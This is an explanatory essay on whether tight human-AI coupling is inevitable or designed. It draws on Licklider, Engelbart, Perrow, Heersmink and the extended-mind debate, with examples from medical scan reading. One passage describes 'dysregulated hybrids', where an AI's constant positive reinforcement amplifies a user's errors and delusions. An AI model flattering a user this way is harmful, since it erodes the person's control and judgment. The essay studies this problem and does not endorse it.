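# Tight Coupling Between Humans and AI: Inevitable Trajectory or Design Choice

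## Where the idea of joining human and machine thinking comes from

A person and an AI system are coupled when each influences the other, so that the state of each depends on the other. A search engine and its user are loosely coupled, because the query shapes the results and the results shape the next query. Coupling is tight when the influence is fast, continuous and hard to interrupt, leaving little time or slack for either side to act alone. A joint system is the person and the AI system treated as the single unit that does the work. Some writers hold that efficiency and competition will make the coupling in such systems ever tighter, whatever people prefer. Others hold that laws, institutions and designers decide how tight it becomes, and a third group expects humans to drop out of the work altogether.

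Reading medical scans can illustrate all three possibilities. In the loosest arrangement, the doctor studies a chest scan, forms an opinion, and then opens a program to measure a shadow or look up a rare disease. The program is a tool, and if it crashes, the doctor finishes a little later. In a tight joint system, the program has already sorted the morning's scans by urgency, and it drafts the report as the doctor speaks. It also marks suspicious regions while the doctor is still looking, which affects where the doctor looks next, and it updates the marks after every correction. Under replacement, the program reads the scan and sends out the report without a doctor.

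### Symbiosis and augmentation

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider drew nearly the same distinctions in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), when users typically prepared a job for a computer and waited while it ran. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food, since its larva feeds inside the fig. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would before long be "coupled together very tightly" in a similar partnership.

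Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two existing arrangements. Older machines had only extended the human arm or eye, so the system contained one organism and equipment to help it. In the large military and industrial control systems of the 1950s, the operators mostly did whatever could not feasibly be automated. They were there more to help than to be helped, and Licklider saw these systems as automation that had fallen short of its goal, not as symbiosis. The same description would fit a hospital whose software reads every scan and passes only the blurred ones to a doctor. Although the hospital still employs a doctor, the arrangement is closer to unfinished replacement than to partnership.

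Computers in 1960 solved problems that somebody had already formulated in full. Licklider wanted to couple people and computers closely so that the computer could help faster, and earlier, while a person was still working out the question. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives twenty feet of printed numbers a week later, after the battle is over. In 1957 he recorded his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding data, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, it took several hours of calculation to put six experiments into comparable form, and then a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one man observing himself is a weak sample, but the division of labor he drew from it has lasted. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and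 judge the results, and machines would do the routine work between decisions. He expected the computer to have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, which make up most of the work of reading a scan.

In the field's founding paper, Licklider described tight coupling between people and computers as something that certain jobs would need for a limited time. A military commander might have ten minutes for a critical decision and would want to speak to the machine directly. A corporation president had time for briefings and conferences, and would take up symbiosis only as a hobby. Licklider expected machines to eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered theirs alone. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do significant military thinking by 1980, which by his reckoning left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen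 to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He argued that everybody in a modern culture is already augmented by language, physical artifacts, methods of working and training in all of these. On this view, a memo is the work of a whole system that includes a trained person, pencil, paper, vocabulary and office habits. Engelbart called this system H-LAM/T (human using language, artifacts and methodology, in which he is trained) and proposed to redesign it as engineers redesign any other system.

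Engelbart's best-known illustration is an architect working at a screen three feet across. The architect draws an excavation into a hillside, specifies walls and floors, shifts the whole building five feet, and calls up handbook data from the computer, which Engelbart called a "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. A simpler example, a typewriter that can copy passages from old drafts, is more important to his argument. Easy copying makes it practical to write thoughts down in any order and rearrange them later. This makes more complicated trains of thought manageable, which makes new ways of organizing work worth trying. One new tool can thus change both the simpler abilities it relies on and the more complex ones built on it.

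Engelbart also thought that if this change were left to the market, equipment would arrive slowly and people would alter their habits a little at a time. He believed a research program could guide and speed up the process, and that once it had demonstrated the gains, competitive people would create demand for more radical machines. His plan therefore included competition from the beginning, but as something people would start deliberately.

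Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces sixty years of argument to these two texts. Licklider's computer is a partner one interacts with, and Engelbart's is a system one works inside. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman now argues for Engelbart's side. He wants designers to stop building "teammates" and build "supertools" that combine high levels of automation and human control. The contrast is useful but a little too simple. Tong calls Licklider's machine a co-equal partner, although Licklider gave it secondary status in diagnosis, and Engelbart's word "clerk" suggests a helper more than an environment. The choice of metaphor also doesn't determine how tight the coupling is. For example, the architect adjusts the drawing after every response on the screen, and is therefore more tightly coupled to a "tool" than many office workers are to a "colleague".

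### Language models and agents

Licklider noted that people give each other goals, whereas the computers of his day needed every step spelled out. This obstacle took six decades to overcome. A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and run in a loop. A person states a goal, the model produces a step, software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model, which produces the next step. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the person after each reply, an agent may continue for hours.

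These systems have spread quickly. In 2026, less than four years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that its models had reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, CTV News reported. The user count measures only reach, since it counts someone who asks for a recipe the same as a programmer who works with the model all day.

The usual measure of how large a job a model can finish alone comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and reports the task length at which a model still succeeds half the time, measured in human working time rather than the model's running time. It also publishes a stricter figure for 80 percent success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the half-success figures as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original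 ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is uncertain, with a METR range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success takes judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

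Agents' measured success rates are lower in real workplaces than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. The rate also varies widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam applies a stricter test, asking how long a task can be if an agent has to succeed four times out of five. He calculates that the limit is a task that takes a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate the OpenAI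 figure 33-fold. Real tasks are often less self-contained and harder to check than benchmark tasks. Naam's figures matter more than OpenAI's completion rates to someone who must rely on the result, but less to someone who can easily discard failures.

These hours don't apply to the doctor, because METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Within that field, though, humans and AI still do most of the work together. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses AI to develop AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and gain most of their speed from using AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

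### The merge

In December 2017, five years before ChatGPT, OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman gave the idea of joining people and machines a new name in *The Merge* and made a much stronger claim, that the joining had already begun. He argued that phones control what people do and when, feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. People then improve the algorithms, which influence people again. The merge might end with electrodes in the brain, or with everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it probably could not be stopped, because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them. He also thought it was the best available outcome, since two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. In the alternative he described, humanity starts up digital intelligence and then fades into a side branch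 of evolution.

The argument that someone will eventually build brain implants or superhuman AI does not show that most people will join themselves to either. Hudson (2017), who replied within days, doubted that the merge had started and noted a further assumption, that the machines will want to bring people along. Altman closed by asking for worldwide coordination, which makes sense only if people can still influence what form the merge takes. He now has a part in shaping it through his brain-interface company, which The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* describes. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company was valued at $850 million before its full launch.

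Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, took up Altman's term "the merge" in 2024 in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He compares the merge to writing, which changed what people could think because a thought on a page can be inspected and built upon. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that the notebook is part of the mind. Ball treats the merge as a matter of degree and thinks it may not require surgery. He counts earphones that filter street noise in real time as an early case, and suggests that a better user interface might be enough.

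Ball's account of the cause is more careful than Altman's. He compares the merge to the spread of electricity, which no one person ordered, and expects it to result from "innumerable sets of decisions" by people everywhere. Yet he assumes that brain-reading devices will eventually arrive in ordinary consumer products, and he suspects that people must merge to keep up with AI. He wants individuals to be free to refuse, but doubts that markets alone will let them, because those who merge are likely to outcompete those who do not. He thinks protecting those who refuse would in the long run take some kind of government intervention. It is consistent to describe the merge as both a product of people's choices and something individuals may be unable to avoid. Electrification also came from many separate decisions, and a household in 1950 could hardly have reversed it.

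### Inevitable or chosen?

Whether AI use is inevitable or chosen depends on which of the doctor's three arrangements is under discussion. People already use AI as a loose tool, but they disagree about whether anyone can keep using it only that way. A doctor who insists on forming an opinion before opening the program may read fewer scans in a day than a colleague who lets the program go first, and if the hospital rewards volume, it will need a rule to protect the first doctor's habit. This is an example of Ball's worry about opting out.

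The dispute over a tight joint system is about degree. The software company, the hospital and possibly a regulator decide among them whether the marks appear before or after the doctor's first look, how many minutes each scan gets, and whether the doctor can switch the marks off. Calling tight coupling inevitable means predicting that nearly all companies, hospitals and regulators under similar pressure will make the same choices. The prediction could be right for emergency rooms and wrong for clinics where a report can wait a few days, much as Licklider expected it to hold for the commander but not for the corporation president.

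Whether a program can replace the doctor depends partly on whether it can read scans well enough alone, which no hospital controls, and partly on whether a report may go out without a doctor's name on it, which legislatures, courts and insurers do control. Replacement, rather than tight coupling, could also be the inevitable outcome. If efficiency brings the doctor and the program together, it may also favor removing the doctor once the doctor is the slower part, so anyone who expects the joint system to be permanent needs a reason why that wouldn't happen. Licklider offered none, because he expected machines to surpass people eventually. For someone who shares that expectation, only the length of the partnership is open to choice, and Licklider estimated that it could last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

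## What makes a human and an AI system tightly coupled

A forecast that people and AI will become more tightly coupled needs a way to measure tightness, and writers use "tight" in at least three senses. A process may leave the person no time to step in, the person and the machine may exchange a lot of information in both directions, or the person's judgment may depend on how the machine represents the situation. Coupling can be tight in one sense and loose in another. Someone who supervises software that trades shares in milliseconds has no time to step in, yet may exchange almost no information with it all day. A novelist who reworks a chapter with a chatbot for weeks exchanges a great deal with it, but can pause at any time.

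### Speed and slack

The sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the first sense in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators could easily have handled each of four failures separately, but the failures happened together, the instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that in a tightly coupled system, the work can't wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. People have a chance to improvise in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have only the buffers and substitutes that a designer built in beforehand.

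Perrow distinguished coupling from complexity. A dam is simple enough that engineers can understand what happened when a part fails, but it is tightly coupled, so they can't stop the failure from spreading to other parts. A university is complex and full of unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled because someone can fill in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. The accidents that Perrow considered inevitable require both complexity and tight coupling. In an AI system, a language model whose answers nobody can predict adds complexity, while letting the system act on those answers immediately makes it more tightly coupled.

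Time pressure may come from the work as much as from the machine. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, a tightly coupled process must finish within a certain time once it has started, and hospitals are the only health care organizations that fit this description. A doctor reading the scan of a suspected stroke is in such a process, but a doctor using the same software to read a routine follow-up scan usually isn't.

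Perrow granted that tight coupling may be needed for the cheapest operation and the highest throughput. He also noted that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the safety researchers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also attribute the system's safety to deliberate decoupling. Controllers keep enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous, and they hand planes over between sectors that otherwise don't interact. But the researchers find Perrow too pessimistic about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. They argue that the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, such as extra safety devices, which adds complexity. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system or decouple its parts.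 The researchers concede that tightly coupled designs often do more and do it more efficiently, but they argue that simpler, decoupled ones can usually achieve the same basic goals. How much risk to accept for the extra efficiency is partly a moral and political question, which they think engineers can inform but not settle.

### Two-way exchange

Philosophers who study how people think with objects usually describe coupling as an exchange of information. *Mind and artifact* (Heersmink, 2012) distinguishes one-way influence, two-way influence and "continuous reciprocal causation". *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) gives examples of each. A driver gets information from a road sign but can't alter it. A shopper writes a list and later reads it, so information goes both ways, but the list stays the same in between. Someone drafting an academic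 paper is in a continuous exchange with the page. The writer uses the outline to work out details, then changes the outline to fit them, and each step depends on the one before.

Unlike a written draft, an AI system can adjust to its user, so Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, sets a higher bar for what he calls bidirectional adaptation. The AI has to adapt to the particular user, beyond what it has learned about people in general. The user has to adapt to the particular system, so that losing it hurts performance more than switching between equivalent tools would. The two adaptations also have to depend on each other over a sustained period, for which Zhao proposes at least six months. The user's adaptation alone, such as getting used to a spell-checker, doesn't make a tool part of the user's thinking.

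Zhao writes the condition as I(H; A) > τ, where H and A are the states of the human and the AI at a given time, I is their mutual information, and τ is a threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero when the two are independent. High mutual information doesn't prove coupling, since an outside cause could drive both states. For example, a programmer and a coding assistant may both start writing code differently because the company has adopted a new programming language. Zhao sensibly lists causal coupling as a separate criterion. He cites one study of programmers who reorganized their thinking around an assistant and another of users whose opinions moved toward a chatbot's, but admits that neither measured all three parts of bidirectional adaptation.

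### Judgment that depends on the machine

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a counterfactual test for the third sense. A judgment is complementary if the person could in principle have formed it by independent means, and hybrid if it could not have had the same content without the machine's representations. The paper's clearest example of a hybrid judgment is that of a surgeon using a robotic system that overlays earlier scans, live sensor data and an AI's classification of tissue on the surgeon's view. The surgeon sees and acts on boundaries and danger zones that would otherwise be invisible. A judge who weighs a computer's risk score against the facts of the case and the law makes a complementary judgment, because the score is one more piece of information.

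Many cases fall in between. A clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care may come to recognize dangerous patterns the way the system's models do. Baum and Laux call this clinician's judgment hybrid, even when the clinician overrules the system. They do so even though the clinician is only on the loop, meaning that the system sends alerts on its own and the clinician can correct them. A person and an AI can also rely on each other at every step of a task and still form their judgments separately. Baum and Laux call such a team complementary, however tightly its tasks are coupled.

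A judgment counts as complementary if the person could have reached it without the program. A doctor who accepts every mark on a scan without looking hard meets this test, because the doctor could have reached the same conclusion from the bare image, but the hospital gets no independent check. What a person could have done also depends on the time and other instruments that the comparison allows. Given an afternoon with the original scans, a surgeon might work out some of the boundaries that an overlay shows at once. A doctor with three minutes per scan may depend on the program for judgments that would be complementary with thirty, so reducing the time available can create dependence without any change to the software.

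### Heersmink's eight dimensions

In the 2014 paper, Heersmink divides integration into eight dimensions, all matters of degree, and argues that a person and an object are more tightly coupled the higher they score on these dimensions. One dimension, information flow, covers the direction of the exchange and its bandwidth, the amount of information a person takes in or puts out per unit of time. Pilots need high bandwidth to land a plane. Clear maps and practice in reading maps both increase bandwidth.

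Reliability is dependable access. Heersmink gives the example of a compass that works perfectly but is useless on a hike because it weighs 50 kilograms. A paper diary never runs out of battery, but an online calendar is still available if the phone is stolen. Durability is how long the relationship lasts, and it ranges from a shopping list used once to a calculator an accountant uses regularly. Heersmink distinguishes how long each use lasts from how often it recurs, since many people use a calculator for a few seconds at a time throughout their lives.

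Trust means taking the information to be true, with or without evaluating it. Heersmink describes an Australian phone commercial in which a child at home adds items to the shopping list a parent is reading in the store. People trust their own lists because they wrote them, but that reason is weaker when someone else can edit the list through a networked device. With AI, a high trust score can be a warning sign. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic endorsement, the habit of accepting output without evaluating it, as the main way human-AI teams fail.

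Procedural transparency is the ease of using an object without thinking about how. An abacus is less transparent in this sense to a beginner, who has to attend to the beads, than to an expert. Informational transparency is the ease of understanding what the object presents. Almost anyone can interpret a photograph, but interpreting a brain scan takes training. Neither kind of transparency depends on seeing how a machine reached its answer, so a chatbot's fluent paragraph is as informationally transparent as a newspaper's, even if nobody can trace the computation behind it.

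Individualization is how far the user has adapted the object to personal needs, for example by underlining and annotating a book. Heersmink calls it entrenchment when the user's habits have also changed to fit the object, as with a Locke scholar whose routines have formed around heavily annotated volumes. The last dimension, transformation, covers lasting changes in the person's brain and skills and in the object itself. For example, children learn to calculate on paper before they can do it in their heads. A visitor who has used a city map for long enough no longer needs it. This case is awkward for Heersmink because a high degree of transformation ends the coupling.

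The dimensions affect one another. Frequent use often leads to individualization, which tends to increase trust and both kinds of transparency. The philosopher Robert Clowes suggested that trust and transparency matter most, at least for external memory, but Heersmink declined to rank the dimensions because a ranking would encourage people to overlook the lower ones. Without weights, the dimensions can't be combined into a total score, so one joint system is clearly more tightly coupled than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

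### Five hard examples

Few real comparisons meet that condition. The table below rates five systems on Heersmink's dimensions, Perrow's lack of slack, and Baum and Laux's hybrid judgment. The coding agent works with automatic approval, so it doesn't ask its user before each step. The AI companion is a chatbot that remembers its user and talks like a friend. The brain implant decodes signals from the brain so that a paralyzed person can move a cursor. The ratings are rough judgments about typical use.

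| | Calculator | Satellite navigation | Coding agent | AI companion | Brain implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of slack | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Information flow | Low | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Reliability | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Durability | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Trust | High | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Procedural transparency | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
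| Informational transparency | High | High | Low | High | High |
| Individualization | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Transformation | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Hybrid judgment | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low |

Only one of the ten possible pairs has a clear order. Satellite navigation scores at least as high as the calculator in every row, but it would not if drivers trusted its directions slightly less than they trust a calculator's results. Few people would call the calculator tightly coupled to its user, yet it scores higher than the brain implant on reliability, trust and procedural transparency.

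In some respects, the implant is the tightest coupling possible. A cursor that lags by a second is hard to steer, and the user and the decoder adjust to each other. But the user decides where the cursor should go, and could form that intention without the implant. An implant that fed images chosen by an AI into the brain could influence the user's intentions too. Altman's merge could take the form of either electrodes or a close friendship with a chatbot, and the chatbot may be more tightly coupled to the user's judgment. The timing is loose, since the user can leave a message until tomorrow, but after months of conversation, the user's view of a quarrel with a sister may owe a good deal to how the chatbot has described it.

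The coding agent has the opposite profile. If it needs approval for each step, it waits until the user agrees, but if the user only has a few seconds to object, it goes ahead by default. Baum and Laux regard this as a change in the person's causal role, not just a higher degree of automation. With automatic approval, the user may not have even those few seconds. The agent's steps follow one another without slack, while it exchanges almost nothing with its user, who may be asleep. This arrangement is tight in Perrow's sense and loose in Heersmink's, and it is already close to replacement. A forecast of "tighter coupling" could therefore mean that people and machines will exchange more with each other, or that people will have less chance to take part.

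### Regulated and dysregulated hybrids

*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) sorts human-AI pairs by how cognitively complex the AI is, how rich and persistent the exchange is, and how much feedback control the human has. An instrumental hybrid, such as a person using a robot vacuum cleaner or the early chatbot ELIZA, combines a simple AI, a thin exchange and strong human control. In a co-operative hybrid, the human and the AI are both capable but the exchange is still moderate or low, as when someone uses a language model as a collaborator. The pairing lasts only while their goals and behavior overlap, and someone has to keep them aligned. In an integrated hybrid, the exchange is so rich that perception, control and decisions are spread across the human and the AI. Solé and colleagues put future brain-computer interfaces and people who are tightly coupled to a language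 model in this class.

Solé and colleagues then divide integrated hybrids by how much control the human keeps. In a regulated hybrid, the person can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the pair does. Tight integration makes this pair more robust, because corrections spread quickly. In a dysregulated hybrid, which they call a "humanbot", the exchange is just as rich but the person's control has weakened. The causes they list include social isolation, emotional imbalance, cognitive impairment and over-attachment to an AI that constantly offers positive reinforcement. The feedback then amplifies errors and delusions. Solé and colleagues emphasize that this can happen to people of any cognitive ability.

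Solé and colleagues illustrate their classes with examples but don't measure how many people belong in each. They also apply the split only to integrated hybrids, though it would be useful for other hybrids too. For example, the coding agent with automatic approval combines a capable model, limited exchange with its user and weak human control. The limited exchange makes it a co-operative hybrid, but the scheme has no name for one that nobody regulates.

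### How a shared error can grow

A small model shows how the same link can either let errors fade or make them grow. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a person and an AI work in rounds, and that h and m are the sizes of the error in the human's and the machine's view of some matter. From one round to the next, a share a of each error persists, and a share k passes to the other party:

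next h = a·h + k·m

next m = a·m + k·h

If both start with the same error, it is multiplied by a + k each round. Suppose a is 0.7. Without coupling, k is zero and less than 3 percent of the error remains after ten rounds. With k at 0.2, the multiplier is 0.9, so the error still shrinks toward zero, but 35 percent of it remains after ten rounds. With k at 0.4, the multiplier is 1.1, and after ten rounds the error is 2.6 times the original. The error grows whenever k is above 0.3. Since a is the same in every case, this growth doesn't require either party to become more careless.

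Each round multiplies the difference between the two errors by a − k, which is 0.5 in the looser pair and 0.3 in the tighter one. The tighter pair therefore reaches agreement sooner, even as its shared error grows. Suppose k is 0.4 and only the AI is wrong at first, by 1. After two rounds, the AI's error is 0.65 and the person's is 0.56. The person could easily mistake this quick agreement for confirmation.

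For errors to grow, they must also pass in both directions. If they pass at different rates each way, the square root of the product of the two rates replaces k. With a rate of 0.4 from the AI to the person and 0.1 from the person to the AI, the multiplier is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and the error dies out. A hospital could get this effect by letting the program mark scans for the doctor but not letting the doctor's unchecked corrections change later marks.

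The model leaves out the benefit that Solé and colleagues expect from a regulated hybrid. If the person and the AI catch each other's mistakes, closer contact might lower a as it raises k. With a at 0.5 and k at 0.4, the multiplier is 0.9 again, and the error shrinks. Only measurement can show which effect is larger in a given system. Real errors also stop growing eventually, because someone outside the pair notices them or their consequences become obvious. How large they get before then depends partly on how quickly the pair interacts. At a multiplier of 1.1, an error doubles in a little over seven rounds. That takes about a week if the pair has one exchange a day, and a colleague may spot the problem in that time, but it takes little more than a minute if they have one every ten seconds.

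## When a human and an AI count as one larger thinking system

A larger cognitive system is a joint system that counts as one thinker, and some philosophers believe that a person with the right kind of tool already forms one. Tight coupling alone isn't enough, since tennis players respond to each other many times a minute and nobody regards them as a single player.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for this view is in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into slots. They take about a second to imagine a shape turned by 90 degrees, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose and press a button that turns it on the screen. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's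 rotation is part of the player's thinking, so is the rotation on the screen, because only the location differs. Under what philosophers now call the parity principle, a process that would count as thinking inside the head also counts as thinking outside it.

To extend the argument from processes to beliefs, they compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. The argument has three premises:

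1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address.
2. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, wherever it is located.
3. The notebook entry plays that role for Otto.

It follows that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, and that part of his mind lies outside his head. The first premise is hard to reject, since people don't lose their beliefs when they fall asleep. The argument depends most on the second premise, which is a version of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job.

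Clark and Chalmers defend the third premise by arguing that the differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto has to read his entry, but the robot in *The Terminator* also sees its memories displayed in front of it. They add that explaining Otto's walk by his beliefs about the notebook takes "one step too many". But the extra step is sometimes useful, because it explains why Otto searches his coat for the notebook before he leaves home, which Inga never needs to do.

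Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant, the information is easy to get, and he automatically endorses what he reads. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past and wrote it down for that reason. They are confident that the first three features matter but unsure about the fourth.

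### A chatbot in place of the notebook

Constant availability depends on the user. Someone who consults an AI assistant before nearly every email, purchase and decision may meet this condition, but someone who opens it twice a week doesn't. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet of 1998 to fail several of their conditions, except perhaps for a person who was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Smartphones have made the first two traits common. A brief outage wouldn't rule out an assistant, since Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps.

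An assistant is also easy to access but, unlike a page in Otto's notebook, it may answer the same question differently tomorrow. The user has reliable access to an ability to produce answers, more than to any particular answer.

Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition to apply. Language models' output tends to sound confident whether or not it is right, so *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that users should not endorse it automatically, and that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". This has the strange result that a chatbot becomes part of a user's mind only if the user is careless. The condition may be too strict, since people also doubt their own memories and go back to check whether they locked the door. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extender", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, which doesn't require automatic endorsement.

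If an assistant saves notes on what a user tells it, those notes could meet all four conditions, much as Otto's entries do. A new answer to a question the user has never considered fails the fourth condition. That answer might still be part of the user's thinking, because the Tetris argument is about processes and doesn't require a stored belief.

The provider can also replace the model, change its instructions or withdraw it overnight. Clark and Chalmers hold that Inga still has her belief even though someone could tamper with it, but surgeons almost never rewrite people's memories, whereas providers update their models routinely. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had inserted into his notebook, and leave the question open. They do conclude that Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but whose notebook lists the museum as being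 on 51st Street, believes it is there. That case doesn't answer the question, because Twin Otto made the mistake himself.

The fourth condition would keep a stranger's edits to the notebook from counting as Otto's beliefs, since he never endorsed them. It would also exclude most of what an assistant generates. Without the condition, far more AI output could count as belief, but a provider could then change what millions of people believe without their knowledge. In either case, a current assistant does not easily replace the notebook.

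### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that a notebook can affect someone's thinking at every step without being part of it, just as nerve cells cause a muscle to contract without being part of the muscle. They call it the coupling-constitution fallacy to treat something as part of a thinking system because it is coupled to one. To illustrate the fallacy, they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and give what they take to be Clark's answer, that it was coupled to the mathematician. If constant use and trust were enough to make a notebook part of someone's memory, they argue, a rock that the person always carried and relied on would be part of it too.

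Defenders can reply that Otto's case depends on the notebook's role as well as on coupling. The notebook entry does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, which is to store the address and guide the trip to 53rd Street, and the rock does neither. Adams and Aizawa don't accept that this role is enough. They want a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that it must involve non-derived content. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only because English speakers have agreed on it, while brain states, on their view, have meaning without any such agreement. They also argue that human memory obeys psychological laws that notebooks don't.

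Clark objects that people can think with imagined Venn diagrams, whose overlapping circles have a conventional meaning. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention determines what circles on paper mean, but that a mental image of those circles may get its meaning in another way. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), Clark attributes much of the dispute to "mutual failures of communication". He argues that Adams and Aizawa's account can't rule out extended minds without further, implausible claims.

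Other defenders gave up the comparison with memory. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that "second wave" theorists think a tool can complement the brain without doing anything the brain does. In long multiplication on paper, for example, the written columns do something that few people can do in their heads. Kirchhoff (2014) argues that this approach resolves the fallacy because shared norms govern how people manipulate such tools. Everyone who learns long multiplication learns where to write the carried digit. People have few comparable norms for working with a chatbot, which also does much of the manipulating itself.

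AI has weakened some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence. They argued that devices process information differently from brains, pointing out that brains can handle language, recognize faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while DVD players and cell phones can't. Machines can now do all three. These machines may work on different principles from the brain, so Adams and Aizawa may still be right, but they can no longer cite a difference in ability as evidence. They also argue that nobody could assign meanings to brain states by agreement, because nobody can pick out the right states. Nobody agreed on meanings for a language model's internal states either, and whatever meaning those states have came from training. The case for non-derived content is therefore stronger for a model than for a notebook.

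Even so, a model that can think might be a second thinker, separate from its user. A wife's brain meets every requirement that Adams and Aizawa set, but it is still hers, not her husband's. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in a very interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, or that a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about favorite meals. But the waiter has his own mind, and an increasingly capable AI resembles the waiter more than the notebook.

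Zhao argues that if an AI and its user meet his criteria for coupling, and the AI performs the same function as some part of the user's thinking, skeptics must either reject functionalism or identify something measurable that is missing. But two people can perform the same function, so this test doesn't settle whose thinking it is. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category called "midtended" cognition, between creating something by one's own intention and extending one's mind into a tool. That may be the best description of the novelist who reworks a chapter with a chatbot, since a sentence the chatbot suggested and she kept isn't quite her own idea or quite like an entry in her notebook.

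### Clark on generative AI

Clark, who believed the extended mind thesis more strongly than his co-author Chalmers, returned to it in 2025 in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argues that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, and that their users need "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading their own. These habits can be compatible with automatic endorsement, because people can check a source without checking each thing it provides. After an eye test, for example, people don't question everything they see. Whether a chatbot warrants similar trust depends on how well its past accuracy predicts the accuracy of its next answer, and an update may change that relationship.

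In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model could itself have an extended mind. They built Digital Andy, a GPT-3.5 model connected to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the prompt. The model seems to use the database as Otto uses his notebook.

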